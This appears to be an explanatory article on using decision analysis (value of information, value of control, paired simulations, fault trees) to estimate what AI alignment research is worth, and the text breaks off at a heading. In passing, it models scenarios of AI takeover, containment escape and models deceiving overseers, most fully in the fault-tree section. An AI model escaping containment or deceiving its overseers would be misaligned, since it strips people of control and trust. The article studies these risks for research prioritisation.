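# Estimating the value of AI safety research across possible futures

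## What does it mean to put a value on AI safety research?

AI safety research is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The field has many research programmes but limited money and people, so funders have to choose among them even though researchers disagree about how hard alignment is and how much time remains to work on it.

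Decision analysis can make such choices explicit. The analyst lists possible futures, scores each one, and works out how much the average score would rise if researchers solved a particular problem or answered a particular question. Few published studies do all of this for AI safety. The clearest accounts of the method come mostly from business and from health economics, where funders have to choose among clinical studies.

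### A funder with one budget

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two research programmes, A and B, but cannot tell which future will arrive. A scenario is one internally consistent way the future could go, with settings such as how hard alignment is and how fast AI advances. An outcome measure is the number used to score a future. It could be lives or money, but here it is the probability of a good outcome, where "good" at least excludes catastrophe.

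The example below is made up, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. In it, alignment is either easy or hard, and it is either solved in time or not.

| | Easy (probability 0.6) | Hard (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome if alignment is solved | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Chance of a good outcome if it stays unsolved | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Chance that programme A solves it | 0.8 | 0.1 |
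| Chance that programme B solves it | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a good outcome if the funder picks A | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Chance of a good outcome if the funder picks B | 0.85 | 0.31 |

The last two rows are calculated from the other four. In the easy scenario, for instance, programme A succeeds with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2, so the chance of a good outcome is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

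The expected value of a choice is its average outcome, with each scenario weighted by its probability. Programme A has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.608, and programme B has one of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.634. The funder should pick B, even though A does better in the more likely scenario, because A does much worse in the other one. With no programme, the expected value would be 0.46, so B adds 0.174.

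Uncertainty alone does not change the funder's choice. As Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) explain in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, a guide for health research funders, a risk-neutral decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected payoff, however uncertain that payoff is. Uncertainty starts to matter when the funder can pay to learn more before choosing.

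Two scenarios and two programmes fit in a small table, but a realistic model has many uncertain inputs, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. In the procedure that Fenwick and colleagues describe, the analyst gives every uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a random value from each, runs the model, and records how every option fares. After repeating this perhaps 10,000 times, the analyst takes each option's average result as its expected value. Each round represents one way the world could be; in the example above, about 6,000 of the 10,000 rounds would fall in the easy scenario.

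The health economists give two warnings about this procedure, and both matter more in a field with as little data as AI safety. First, an analyst who leaves out an input because nobody knows its value is in effect treating it as certain, when it should have a wide distribution. Second, if the model is non-linear, running it once with every input at its average gives the wrong expected value.

### What an answer is worth

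Claude Shannon's theory of information, already well known before 1960, measures only how improbable a message is. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, pointed out that by this measure, news of losing all one's money on the stock market carries as much information as news of an unusual supper if the two are equally improbable. His 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984) took the consequences into account. He imagined a perfect clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity before a decision is made, and he calculated the highest fee worth paying.

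That fee, for a clairvoyant who reveals everything uncertain in the model, is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI = E[max over choices of outcome] − max over choices of E[outcome]

Here E stands for the average over scenarios. The two terms differ only in whether the funder chooses after learning the scenario (left) or must make one choice for all scenarios (right). In the example, a funder who knew the scenario would pick A if alignment were easy and B if it were hard, for an average of 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.664. Without that knowledge, the best single choice averages 0.634. The EVPI is the difference, 0.030, or three percentage points of probability.

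We can also calculate the value of perfect information from what Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, call opportunity loss, the difference in payoffs between the best choice for the true state of the world and the choice actually made. A funder who picks B loses nothing if alignment is hard and 0.05 if it is easy. The easy scenario has probability 0.6, so the expected loss is 0.030, which equals the value of perfect information. Raiffa and Schlaifer conclude that further evidence can never justify spending more than the expected loss from choosing now.

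Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the calculation with five simulated draws for three treatments, X, Y and Z. Treatment Y has the best average, 13 units of health benefit per patient, but it is the wrong choice in three of the five draws. Someone who could pick the best treatment in every draw would average 15, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 2 units per patient. The EVPI depends on both the 60 percent chance of error and how much benefit is lost when the choice is wrong. The total also grows with the number of patients. With 100 patients a year for five years, and a discount for later years, it comes to 943 units, worth about $47 million at $50,000 a unit. Similarly, an answer about the difficulty of alignment would help every funder who faces the same choice, so a calculation for one funder understates its total value.

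No real study is a clairvoyant. The expected value of sample information, EVSI, prices one particular imperfect study:

EVSI = E over results of [max over choices of E[outcome given the result]] − max over choices of E[outcome]

Suppose a study identifies the true scenario 80 percent of the time, whether alignment is easy or hard. Before paying for it, the funder has to work out how each result would change the decision. An "easy" result has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. It would raise the probability that alignment is easy from 0.6 to about 0.86, making programme A the better choice, with an expected outcome of 0.796. A "hard" result has probability 0.44. It would lower the probability that alignment is easy to about 0.27, and B would remain the better choice, with an expected outcome of 0.457. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.647, so the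 study is worth 0.013.

A study that is right four times out of five is worth less than half as much as a perfect one. Below about 65 percent accuracy, the study is worth nothing, because A is better than B only when the probability of the easy scenario exceeds roughly 0.74, and a less accurate study cannot raise the funder's estimate that high. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, warn against recommending an intervention because its perfect version has a high value, when the somewhat imperfect version that is actually available has a low one.

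Health economists subtract a study's cost from its EVSI to get the expected net benefit of sampling, and a positive figure justifies the study. EVPI can rule a study out, when even a perfect answer would be worth less than the study costs, but it can't justify one, because a high EVPI means only that some study might be worthwhile.

In AI safety, subtracting the cost from the benefit is awkward because the benefit is a probability and the cost is in dollars. Raiffa and Schlaifer advise finding a common unit by asking what trade-offs the decision-maker would accept. The funder can ask how much probability the same money would have added if spent directly on research. If the study is paid for from the research budget, and the benefit of either programme shrinks in proportion to its budget, the 80 percent study breaks even at just under 7 percent of the budget. A perfect answer would break even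 at just under 15 percent. Proportionality is a strong assumption, since a research programme with half the budget may well achieve much less than half the result, or much more.

The value of information also depends on the funder's starting beliefs, and it is highest when A and B look equally good. They tie when the probability of the easy scenario is 0.74, where the EVPI is about 0.037. A funder who puts that probability at 0.9 already favours A, and perfect information is worth only 0.014 to them. Two funders who disagree only about the odds can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to fund a study of those odds.

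### One question among several

Real models contain more than one uncertain input, and the funder wants to know which is worth investigating. The expected value of partial perfect information, EVPPI, is the price of learning one parameter exactly while the rest stay uncertain:

EVPPI = E over the parameter of [max over choices of E[outcome given the parameter]] − max over choices of E[outcome]

In the A/B example, the scenario is the only unknown parameter, so EVPPI and EVPI are equal. Whether a programme succeeds in a given scenario is left to chance, so the study could not reveal it.

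In Howard's own example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. With no further information, the company's best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its exact cost before bidding would raise the expected profit by only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it.

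The range of the rival bid is only twice as wide as the range of the cost, yet knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much. Howard attributes the gap to what the company can do with each fact. If it knows the rival bid, it can choose to win the contract by bidding just below it, or decline to bid. Knowing its cost lets it avoid bidding on a contract that would lose money, but gives it no control over whether it wins. The same holds in health research, where Fenwick and colleagues find that the most uncertain parameters need not have the highest EVPPI. Removing even a large uncertainty is worth nothing if doing so would not change the decision.

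The value of learning two facts together can also differ from the sum of their separate values. Learning both facts is worth 29/96 to Howard's company, slightly more than the 1/96 and 27/96 it would gain from learning each alone. Knowing its own cost is worth more once the company also knows the rival bid, because it can then take every profitable contract and leave every unprofitable one. For this reason, Fenwick and colleagues recommend calculating EVPPI for a whole group of parameters when one study would inform them all. The traditional way to calculate EVPPI is to run one simulation inside another. The analyst draws a value for the parameter of interest, holds it fixed while every other input varies over a full set of runs, notes which option does best on average, and then repeats the process with a new draw. A companion report, *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, gives guidance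 on choosing among the several methods now available for calculating EVPPI and EVSI.

The most important fact about the future can have an information value of zero. If programme B in the A/B example matched A's 0.8 chance of success in the easy scenario, with the other numbers unchanged, B would be at least as good as A in every scenario. The chance of a good outcome would still vary between 0.90 and 0.31 depending on how hard alignment is, and people would no doubt care a great deal about which it was. But the funder would pick B either way, and so should pay nothing to find out. Solving the alignment problem would still help, as it would in the original example.

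### What a solution is worth

Decision analysts imagine two helpers, a clairvoyant who can reveal the value of an uncertain variable and a wizard who can set it. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) defines the value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay the wizard to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. Matheson and Matheson treat observing a variable, as the clairvoyant does, and controlling it, as the wizard does, as two kinds of intervention on the same decision problem.

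Applied to research, the wizard's miracle is a solved problem. The value of solving is the gain in expected outcome from setting a problem to "solved" in the model:

Value of solving = max over choices of E[outcome with the problem solved] − max over choices of E[outcome]

If alignment is certain to be solved, the chance of a good outcome in the example is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.89. This is 0.256 higher than the 0.634 under programme B, a gain more than eight times the value of knowing the scenario. About three quarters of the gain comes from the hard scenario, where certainty raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.49. In the easy scenario it adds only 0.10, because B already brings the chance to 0.85.

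The two numbers can be so far apart because information helps only if it changes what the funder does, while a solution improves the world directly. After the wizard's visit, it no longer matters whether the funder picks A or B.

O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, an extract from a handbook for managers, states that neither information nor control has any value unless the manager is willing to change a decision. This is correct for information, but it contradicts the formal definition of the value of control, under which the wizard's services can be worth a great deal to a funder who has already settled on a decision. The rule holds for control only if hiring the wizard counts as changing a decision, in which case it is nearly trivial.

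The gap between the value of information and the value of control depends on the model. *The Value of Information and Control*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook on AI, compares them for a fire alarm that someone may have tampered with. The original decision problem has a value of −22.6. A sensor that always detected tampering would raise it to −20.9, and direct control over tampering would raise it to −20.7. Tampering matters there mainly because it makes the alarm less reliable as evidence of fire, so detecting it is nearly as useful as preventing it. In the A/B example, however, alignment directly affects the outcome, and knowing about a failure does not undo it.

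The same textbook has a case in which control does harm. If the decision-maker controls the smoke but cannot see whether there is a fire, the value drops to −23.2, below where it started, because the smoke is no longer evidence of a fire. An AI developer who trained away the visible signs of a fault without fixing the fault itself would be in much the same position.

It is easy to use the phrase "value of information" for both quantities, since research produces knowledge whether it answers a question or yields a method. But using one term for both makes it harder to set priorities, because it would obscure the difference between 0.030 and 0.256 in the example. Some AI safety research does distinguish the two terms. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which uses causal diagrams to study what an AI system has reason to observe or influence, gives each a separate definition and test. It traces the value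 of information to Howard and the value of control to Shachter's 1986 work.

### Setting a problem to "solved"

Shachter and Heckerman distinguish two things the wizard might do. He might force a variable to its single best value regardless of circumstances, and they call the worth of this the value of do. Or he might control how the variable responds to its causes, choosing the best setting for each set of circumstances, and the worth of this is the value of control. The two are equal in the A/B example because solving alignment helps in both scenarios. They would differ if the model had a third scenario in which a solution made things worse, for instance because users with terrible aims gained control of AI systems that reliably did what their users wanted. The value of solving, as most people would calculate it, marks the problem as solved in every scenario, so it corresponds to the value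 of do and would count the third scenario as a loss.

Both calculations assume a clean intervention, which changes the chosen variable and affects everything else only through it. Shachter and Heckerman show how this assumption fails using the example of a software upgrade that is meant to improve a system by fixing bugs but also introduces new ones. Solving alignment might likewise change how quickly companies deploy AI, and a model that switches "unsolved" to "solved" while holding everything else fixed leaves out this effect.

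A subtler error is to let the simulation solve the problem by chance in some runs and then compare those runs with the rest. Shachter and Heckerman call the related passive measure the value of revelation, meaning how much better things look on learning that the variable has come out well. Suppose the funder has picked B. The share of futures that end well is 0.913 when B succeeds and 0.377 when it fails, a difference of 0.536. But B succeeds more often when alignment is easy, so its successes include a disproportionate number of futures that would have gone fairly well anyway. Solving alignment in every future rather than in none raises the share that end well from 0.46 to 0.89, a difference of only 0.43. The analyst can remove this bias by using paired runs, which simulate each future twice and change only whether the problem is solved.

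The figure of 0.43 also differs from the 0.256 given earlier, but both are correct because they use different baselines. The 0.43 compares a certain solution with a world that has no research programme, while the 0.256 compares it with a world in which B is already under way. A published value of solving is hard to interpret unless the reader knows its baseline.

Either way, the value of a solution that is certain to work is an upper limit for research programmes. Howard compared clairvoyance to the Carnot engine, an ideal that no real engine matches but that engineers use to measure real ones, and a certain solution is the same kind of benchmark for research programmes. An imperfect solution keeps a larger share of its maximum value than imperfect information does. A method that worked nine times out of ten in either scenario would still add 0.213 of the possible 0.256, while a study of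 the scenario with 90 percent accuracy would keep about 0.021 of its 0.030.

Poole and Mackworth note that most actions affect the world directly as well as providing information, and the same is usually true of research. A year of work on programme B, for example, would probably reveal something about how hard alignment is, whether or not it solved anything. A full valuation would count both effects.

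An estimate of a research programme's value would also have to count its odds of success, which the value of solving alignment leaves out. Solving alignment is worth 0.70 in the hard scenario (0.80 minus 0.10) but only 0.25 in the easy one. Programme A still adds more in the easy scenario (0.20) than in the hard one (0.07), because it rarely succeeds when alignment is hard. Programme B adds more in the hard scenario (0.21) than in the easy one (0.15).

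## How do simulated futures show what solving alignment would be worth?

The A/B example has two scenarios, so its value of solving takes one line of arithmetic. With thirty uncertain inputs there is no such line, and an analyst has to estimate the value by simulation:

1. Choose an outcome measure. In the example it is whether the future ends well.
2. Write the causal model, which gives each variable a rule for working out its value from its causes and a random draw. In the example, the difficulty of alignment affects both the chance of a solution and the final outcome, and a solution also affects the outcome.
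3. Draw a value for every uncertain input and every chance event. One complete set of draws is one possible future.
4. Run that future twice, once with alignment forced to "solved" and once with alignment left as it falls.
5. Subtract the second outcome from the first, and average the differences over all the futures.
6. Report how widely the differences vary, and in which scenarios they are large.

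Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many infections a vaccine would prevent. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) defines the forcing in step 4 with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator, which replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves all other rules and random draws unchanged. Anything that depends on that variable, such as how soon companies deploy their systems, can still change.

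Running each future twice, with and without a solution, also shows which futures the solution would change. A real person either gets the vaccine or doesn't, so nobody can tell whether a particular infection was preventable. Buffalo and colleagues point out that a simulation can show this, because it can run both cases with the same random numbers. For the A/B example, suppose each future gets a random number between 0 and 100, and ends well if the number is below its percentage chance of a good outcome. In the easy scenario, that chance is 95 percent with a solution and 70 percent without. A future that gets 40 ends well either way, one that gets 80 ends well only with a solution, and one that gets 97 ends badly either way.

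| | Easy futures | Hard futures | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good with or without a solution | 70% | 10% | 46% |
| Good only with a solution | 25% | 70% | 43% |
| Bad with or without a solution | 5% | 20% | 11% |

A solution therefore rescues 43 percent of all futures, compared with never finding one. About two thirds of these are hard futures, though only 40 percent of all futures are.

The 43 percent is an average of two very different figures, 25 and 70 percent. Extra runs reduce only the sampling error, which is about half a percentage point with 10,000 pairs, not the gap between the two figures. Reporting only the sampling error makes the result look much more uniform than it is.

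### Why the two runs should share their luck

If the two runs of a future used separate random draws, part of the difference between them would be chance. Buffalo and colleagues give the variance of the estimated average difference for M pairs of runs:

Variance = (1/M) × [Var(solved) + Var(baseline) − 2 Cov(solved, baseline)]

Here Var is how much the outcome varies from run to run, and Cov, the covariance, is how much the two outcomes rise and fall together. Independent runs have a covariance of zero. Shared draws make it positive, because draws that lead to a good outcome in one run usually do so in the other, and this makes the estimate more precise.

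For the 43-point effect above, sharing the draws reduces the number of runs needed by only about 29 percent. The reduction is far greater for small effects, which are the most that most research projects can achieve. Suppose a project raises the chance of a good outcome from 63.4 to 64.4 percent and never turns a good outcome into a bad one. Estimating that one-point gain with a standard error of 0.2 points takes about 115,000 pairs of independent runs, but only about 2,500 pairs with shared draws.

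Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues tested shared random draws on three examples in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) and found that some applications needed less than a tenth as many runs. They also warn that without properly matched draws, a purely beneficial vaccine can appear to increase disease. A useful safety technique could look harmful for the same reason.

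Analysts usually try to share the draws by starting both runs from the same seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random numbers. Buffalo and colleagues show why this often fails. In their example, person 1 catches a disease, and the program uses the next random number to set the incubation period. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips that step and uses the number to determine whether person 2 is infected. Person 2's outcome may then change for reasons unrelated to the vaccine's protection. A model of AI futures would have the same fault if it drew a date for an attempted AI takeover only in runs where alignment is unsolved, because every later draw in the solved runs would move up by one place.

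The average would still be right given enough runs, since each run is a fair sample of its own case. But much of the saving in runs would disappear, and the three-way sorting of futures would be meaningless. Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the seed and the name of the event, so that skipping one event doesn't change the numbers drawn for another. They also suggest checking this by adding a placebo that uses up random numbers but changes nothing else. If the results differ, the draws are out of step. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* compares twelve interventions with a baseline run by run, and takes care to keep matching runs in step after they start.

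Naming the events takes judgement. If a patient sees a different nurse in the second run, the risk of infection at that appointment could be treated as the same event or a new one. Buffalo and colleagues regard both choices as defensible, but the two choices lead to different comparisons. An AI modeller would face the same choice if the model included a random chance that the leading company's software is stolen, and solving alignment changed which company was in the lead.

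### Why solved futures look better than they should

The main error in this kind of work is to skip the forcing, and to compare futures in which alignment happened to be solved with the rest. Under programme B, the A/B model gives three different answers, depending on the comparison:

| Comparison | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Futures where B succeeded minus futures where B failed | 0.913 − 0.377 = 0.54 | How much more hopeful should we be on hearing that B succeeded than on hearing that it failed? |
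| Forced solved minus forced unsolved | 0.89 − 0.46 = 0.43 | How much difference does a solution make? |
| Forced solved minus B left to run its course | 0.89 − 0.634 = 0.26 | How much would a guaranteed solution add to what we already expect? |

The figure of 0.54 is inflated because easy futures make up 75 percent of B's successes but only 46 percent of its failures. Without the solutions, the futures where B succeeded would still have ended well 55 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the futures where it failed. This difference of 0.17 is unrelated to solving alignment.

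The remaining 0.36 is a real effect, but it is smaller than 0.43 because B tends to succeed in the futures where success matters least. The comparison therefore contains two errors that partly cancel, which an analyst can't count on. Under programme A, which depends even more on alignment being easy, the same comparison gives 0.69, even though a solution does exactly as much good under either programme and A is the worse of the two.

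The other two answers differ only in their baseline. Programme B already supplies 0.17 of the 0.43, and the remaining 0.26 comes from the 52 percent of futures in which B fails. (This 0.17 is B's expected contribution, and only happens to match the head start.)

Another way to remove the bias is to compare solved and unsolved futures within each scenario. The difference is 0.25 in easy futures and 0.70 in hard ones, which averages to 0.43 when weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. This works because difficulty is the only thing in the example that affects both whether alignment is solved and how the future turns out. In a larger model, the analyst would have to hold every such common cause fixed, perhaps including the pace of AI progress and how cautious developers are, whereas forcing the switch removes the bias from all of them at once.

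The same confusion arises outside simulations. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight notes that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself has little effect. Dynomight uses the example to criticise futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by betting on what will happen under each. Traders might expect a lower Tesla share price if the board fires Elon Musk, but the reason may be that a falling price would get him fired. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. Forcing a switch in a simulation also solves it, because the switch then no longer depends on anything else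 in the model.

This matters for models of AI futures because their inputs often must come from people's judgements. If an analyst asks how likely a good outcome is "if alignment is solved" and "if it isn't", forecasters who believe the A/B example and expect programme B could truthfully answer 0.913 and 0.377, which would bias the model before its first run. The analyst should instead ask what would happen if the world were given a solution, however hard alignment turned out to be.

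Discarding simulation runs can cause a similar problem. *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* describes a forecaster who thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She thinks the same of an extinction-level nuclear war, and whichever comes first prevents the other. If she ignores the war, her median date for AGI is 50 years away. If she keeps only the futures in which AGI comes first, the median falls to about 29 years, because an early arrival is more likely to beat the war. (The post gives 33 years, which is the mean.) An analyst who deleted every run that ended in nuclear war, hoping to isolate the risk from AI, would be left with too large a share of futures in which researchers had little time to solve alignment. It is better to switch off war in the model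 and keep all the runs.

### What counts as "solved"?

The definition of "solved" must not include the outcome. If it meant that AI never caused a catastrophe, setting alignment to "solved" in a simulation would also rule out catastrophe, and the value of solving it would be high by definition. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar point about the word "misaligned". Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000, just as its developers wanted. If Transformers later did great harm, anyone judging by consequences would have to call that system misaligned after the fact. Großmann wants the target fixed in advance, as the definition of "solved" must be in a simulation.

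One possible definition of solving alignment has two parts, safety and access to the benefits. Safety means AI systems have not taken power in ways that neither their developers nor their users intended. Access means someone can safely get the main benefits of superintelligent AI from superintelligent agents, which far exceed human experts at nearly every intellectual task. The definition does not require anyone to have used those benefits well, or at all.

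This is a modest standard. Meeting it doesn't guarantee that even more capable systems will be safe, or that a careful developer can keep up with a reckless one. One company might meet it when another company's AI is already out of control. The safety requirement also overlaps with the outcome being simulated, so the modeller should give the solution a date, require safety only up to that date, and simulate what happens next.

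The "unsolved" setting needs a definition too, because forcing the switch to it could mean either of two worlds. One never builds superintelligent agents. It has not solved alignment in this sense, but it has not lost control either, and it has given up some benefits or found them elsewhere. The other builds the agents anyway, hoping they turn out to be aligned. The value of a solution would be very different in the two cases.

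Some researchers doubt that a single switch for alignment makes sense. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find three meanings of alignment in the research literature. It can mean that a system reliably does its task, that it does not create or worsen harmful trends in society, or that it does not pursue harmful goals of its own and so does not try to take over. Progress on one can set back another. Training a model to make fewer false statements should reduce misinformation, but it may also make the model more competent, and so better at deceiving its overseers if it has goals of its own.

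Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve more than one aim. Filtering a model's training data, for instance, may help against both social harms and takeover while barely reducing how well the model does its tasks. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave it to later experiments to measure how often the aims conflict in practice. "The value of solving alignment" has no definite meaning until the modeller picks an aim. Jha and colleagues recommend more specific terms, and a modeller can follow that advice by giving the simulation a separate switch for each subproblem. With three switches, the modeller can run all eight combinations on the same random draws and see whether two solutions together are worth more or less than the sum of their separate values.

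Großmann goes further, arguing that human values are too varied and changeable to give a single target, and that no general method can guarantee that a complex system will meet even a fixed target in every situation. His mathematical evidence concerns worst cases, and he grants that narrow problems are solvable under restricted conditions. If he is right, the "solved" setting describes a world that nobody can reach. The value of solving would still be a valid upper limit, but a funder would learn more from settings that researchers might achieve.

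A simulation can also vary the degree of alignment instead of treating it as either solved or unsolved, for instance by changing how often an AI system fails. Outcomes need not improve in proportion to alignment. Großmann warns that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough when people use a system millions of times. If failures are independent, a system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each use has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in a million uses. Whether alignment is nearly solved at that failure rate depends on whether a single failure can cause a catastrophe or only a nuisance.

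*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that value rises in proportion to progress on alignment. In one example, an AI maximises a measure that rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The highest score physically possible comes from serving the most meals and sacrificing satisfaction completely. In the paper's toy models, catastrophe remains possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees. The paper does not estimate how likely catastrophe is, which would require assumptions about which measures an AI might end up with. Because half a solution could be worth much less than half as much as a full one, an analyst should run several intermediate settings.

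A model should also represent whether alignment is solved separately from whether developers believe it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that having AI agents take over alignment research could convince researchers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. AI agents could produce far more research than people can, with errors that are related in ways that are hard to spot. In a simulation, developers who wrongly believe they have a solution may deploy a system they would otherwise have held back, so those futures may be worse than ones in which everyone knows the problem is open. If the analyst instead sets alignment to "solved" but leaves developers unconvinced, they may never use the safe system they have, and the solution will look less valuable than it is.

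### What remains bad after a solution

In the A/B example, 11 percent of futures end badly even with a solution. A real model has to specify what happens in them, and Großmann's claim that alignment is not sufficient suggests some candidates. A small group of hackers might give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software, but an aligned assistant could make the attack feasible by answering permissible requests to explain the software and help interpret its logs. AI could also make official comments and applications so easy to write that they overwhelm the institutions that have to read them.

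Großmann also argues that well-behaved agents can form badly behaved groups. He cites experiments by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles of the AI company Anthropic. Organisations of several such models met business goals more effectively than single models but scored worse on ethics. He acknowledges that neither this study nor the others he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies are evidence that good behaviour does not automatically carry over from one agent to many, but they don't show how much harm would remain if every agent were aligned.

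The value of solving alignment also depends on who controls an obedient superintelligence. A dictator could use one to make his rule permanent. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, whether or not it escapes control, and that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. On that view, the causal model must link "solved" to some of the dangers as well as to the benefits.

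Suppose that misuse or concentration of power has a 20 percent chance of ruining a future that would otherwise have gone well. If the risk is the same with and without a solution, the increase in the chance of a good outcome from solving alignment falls from 0.43 to 0.34. If the risk exists only in solved futures, because only an obedient AI gives its users that much power, the increase falls to 0.25. Nearly all of that 0.25 comes from the hard scenario. In the easy scenario, a solution raises the chance of a good outcome only from 0.70 to 0.76, and would lower it if the added risk were above about 26 percent.

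The value of other work also depends on whether alignment is solved. In the second version, a complete remedy for misuse and concentration of power would add 0.18 if alignment were solved, but nothing if it were not. A model that left out those dangers would overstate what solving alignment achieves by itself and assign no value to the work needed alongside it.

An analyst can also compare a world in which superintelligence arrives suddenly with one in which a boom in safety research comes first, without modelling a solution to alignment. The score for each world could combine how good the AI's goals are, how good people's goals are, and how many decisions people still make. Leaving more decisions to people would raise the score only if their goals were better than the AI's.

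## What do probability-network models of AI risk show?

Simulating solved and unsolved futures requires a causal model. One way to build one is to break a catastrophe into the events that lead up to it and estimate how likely each event is given the earlier ones. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event is a node, arrows usually run from causes to effects, and a table gives each node's probability for every combination of its causes. The A/B example has three nodes: difficulty, solution and outcome. The analyst represents an intervention by changing one node's table and recalculating everything that depends on it.

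The simplest network is a chain of events that must all happen for harm to occur. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone builds a dangerous AI system with probability 0.5, that the system is misaligned with probability 0.4, and that a misaligned system escapes control with probability 0.2. The risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. Halving any of the three numbers halves the risk, and reducing any of them to zero removes it. Solving any one link therefore has the same value, so a funder can't determine from the chain alone which problem matters most. Ranking the problems requires separate estimates of how far research could lower each probability.

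The result changes when the model has branches. If the same system, once built, also has a 0.1 chance of enabling a catastrophic misuse, the total risk rises to 0.086. Guaranteeing alignment now removes 0.036 of that risk, preventing misuse removes 0.046, and never building the system removes all of it. The ranking of these interventions depends on which branches the modeller thought to include.

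### Where safety measures enter a fault tree

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) diagrammed how one type of disaster could happen. In this scenario, people build a "seed" AI that improves itself repeatedly until it far exceeds human intelligence. The AI gains enough of an advantage to take over the world and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe. The diagram is a fault tree, a tool engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The catastrophe is at the top, and AND gates (all must happen) or OR gates (one is enough) connect each event to its possible causes below.

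Near the top of the tree are six conditions, all of which must hold:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains its advantage.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The branches below show how some of these conditions could come about. A seed AI might have a new design or copy a human brain, and the copying route has three steps that must all succeed: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model, and running it. Self-improvement might be too fast for people to intervene, or slow enough that they can. Five kinds of risk-reducing action then enter at particular points in the tree:

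| Action | What it influences |
|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Each way of building a seed AI, and the chance that someone builds a superintelligence with no containment |
| Encouraging safety research | Every way of failing to make the AI's goals safe |
| Enhancing human abilities | Slow takeoffs, in which enhanced people might keep up with the AI |
| Confining the AI | The AI's escape from containment |
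| Using other AIs to restrain it | The AI's escape from containment |

Barrett and Baum's model has 30 arrows leading from safety research alone. They consider three approaches to safe goals (mathematical proof before launch, shaping the goals as the AI grows, and anything else), five kinds of failure for each, and two periods in which each failure could occur. They draw a separate arrow to each combination because research might help with some much more than others. For example, a coding error before launch is easier to fix than a flawed theory discovered once the AI is improving itself.

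Barrett and Baum treat every event in the tree as either true or false rather than assigning it a probability. They leave estimating the probabilities to future work because doing it rigorously would be a large project of its own. They therefore don't calculate a value of solving or a value of information. The one uncertainty they single out as especially important is which combination of measures would make an AI's goals safe. They mark it in the diagram with gates labelled "AND/OR?".

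A made-up calculation shows how much the value of solving one problem depends on those gates. The tree lists four measures that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and a catch-all for anything else. Suppose each works with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If any one of them is enough, the chance of failure is 0.16 percent, and guaranteeing one measure lowers it by 0.16 percentage points, to zero. If all four are necessary, the chance of failure is 59 percent, and guaranteeing one lowers it by about 10 points. Guaranteeing a measure is therefore worth 64 times as much in the second case, even though the four starting probabilities are the same.

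A gate is easy to get wrong even when the logic seems settled. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then restate the condition with *and*. Only *and* fits their definition of containment, since either safeguard would be enough to stop the AI. If each safeguard independently has an even chance of failing, the probability that containment fails is 75 percent with *or* and 25 percent with *and*.

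Some of the events share causes. Barrett and Baum note that building a seed AI earlier could make its self-improvement slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to design safe goals. An analyst who treated the events as independent and multiplied their probabilities would miss this trade-off.

### A map of the whole debate

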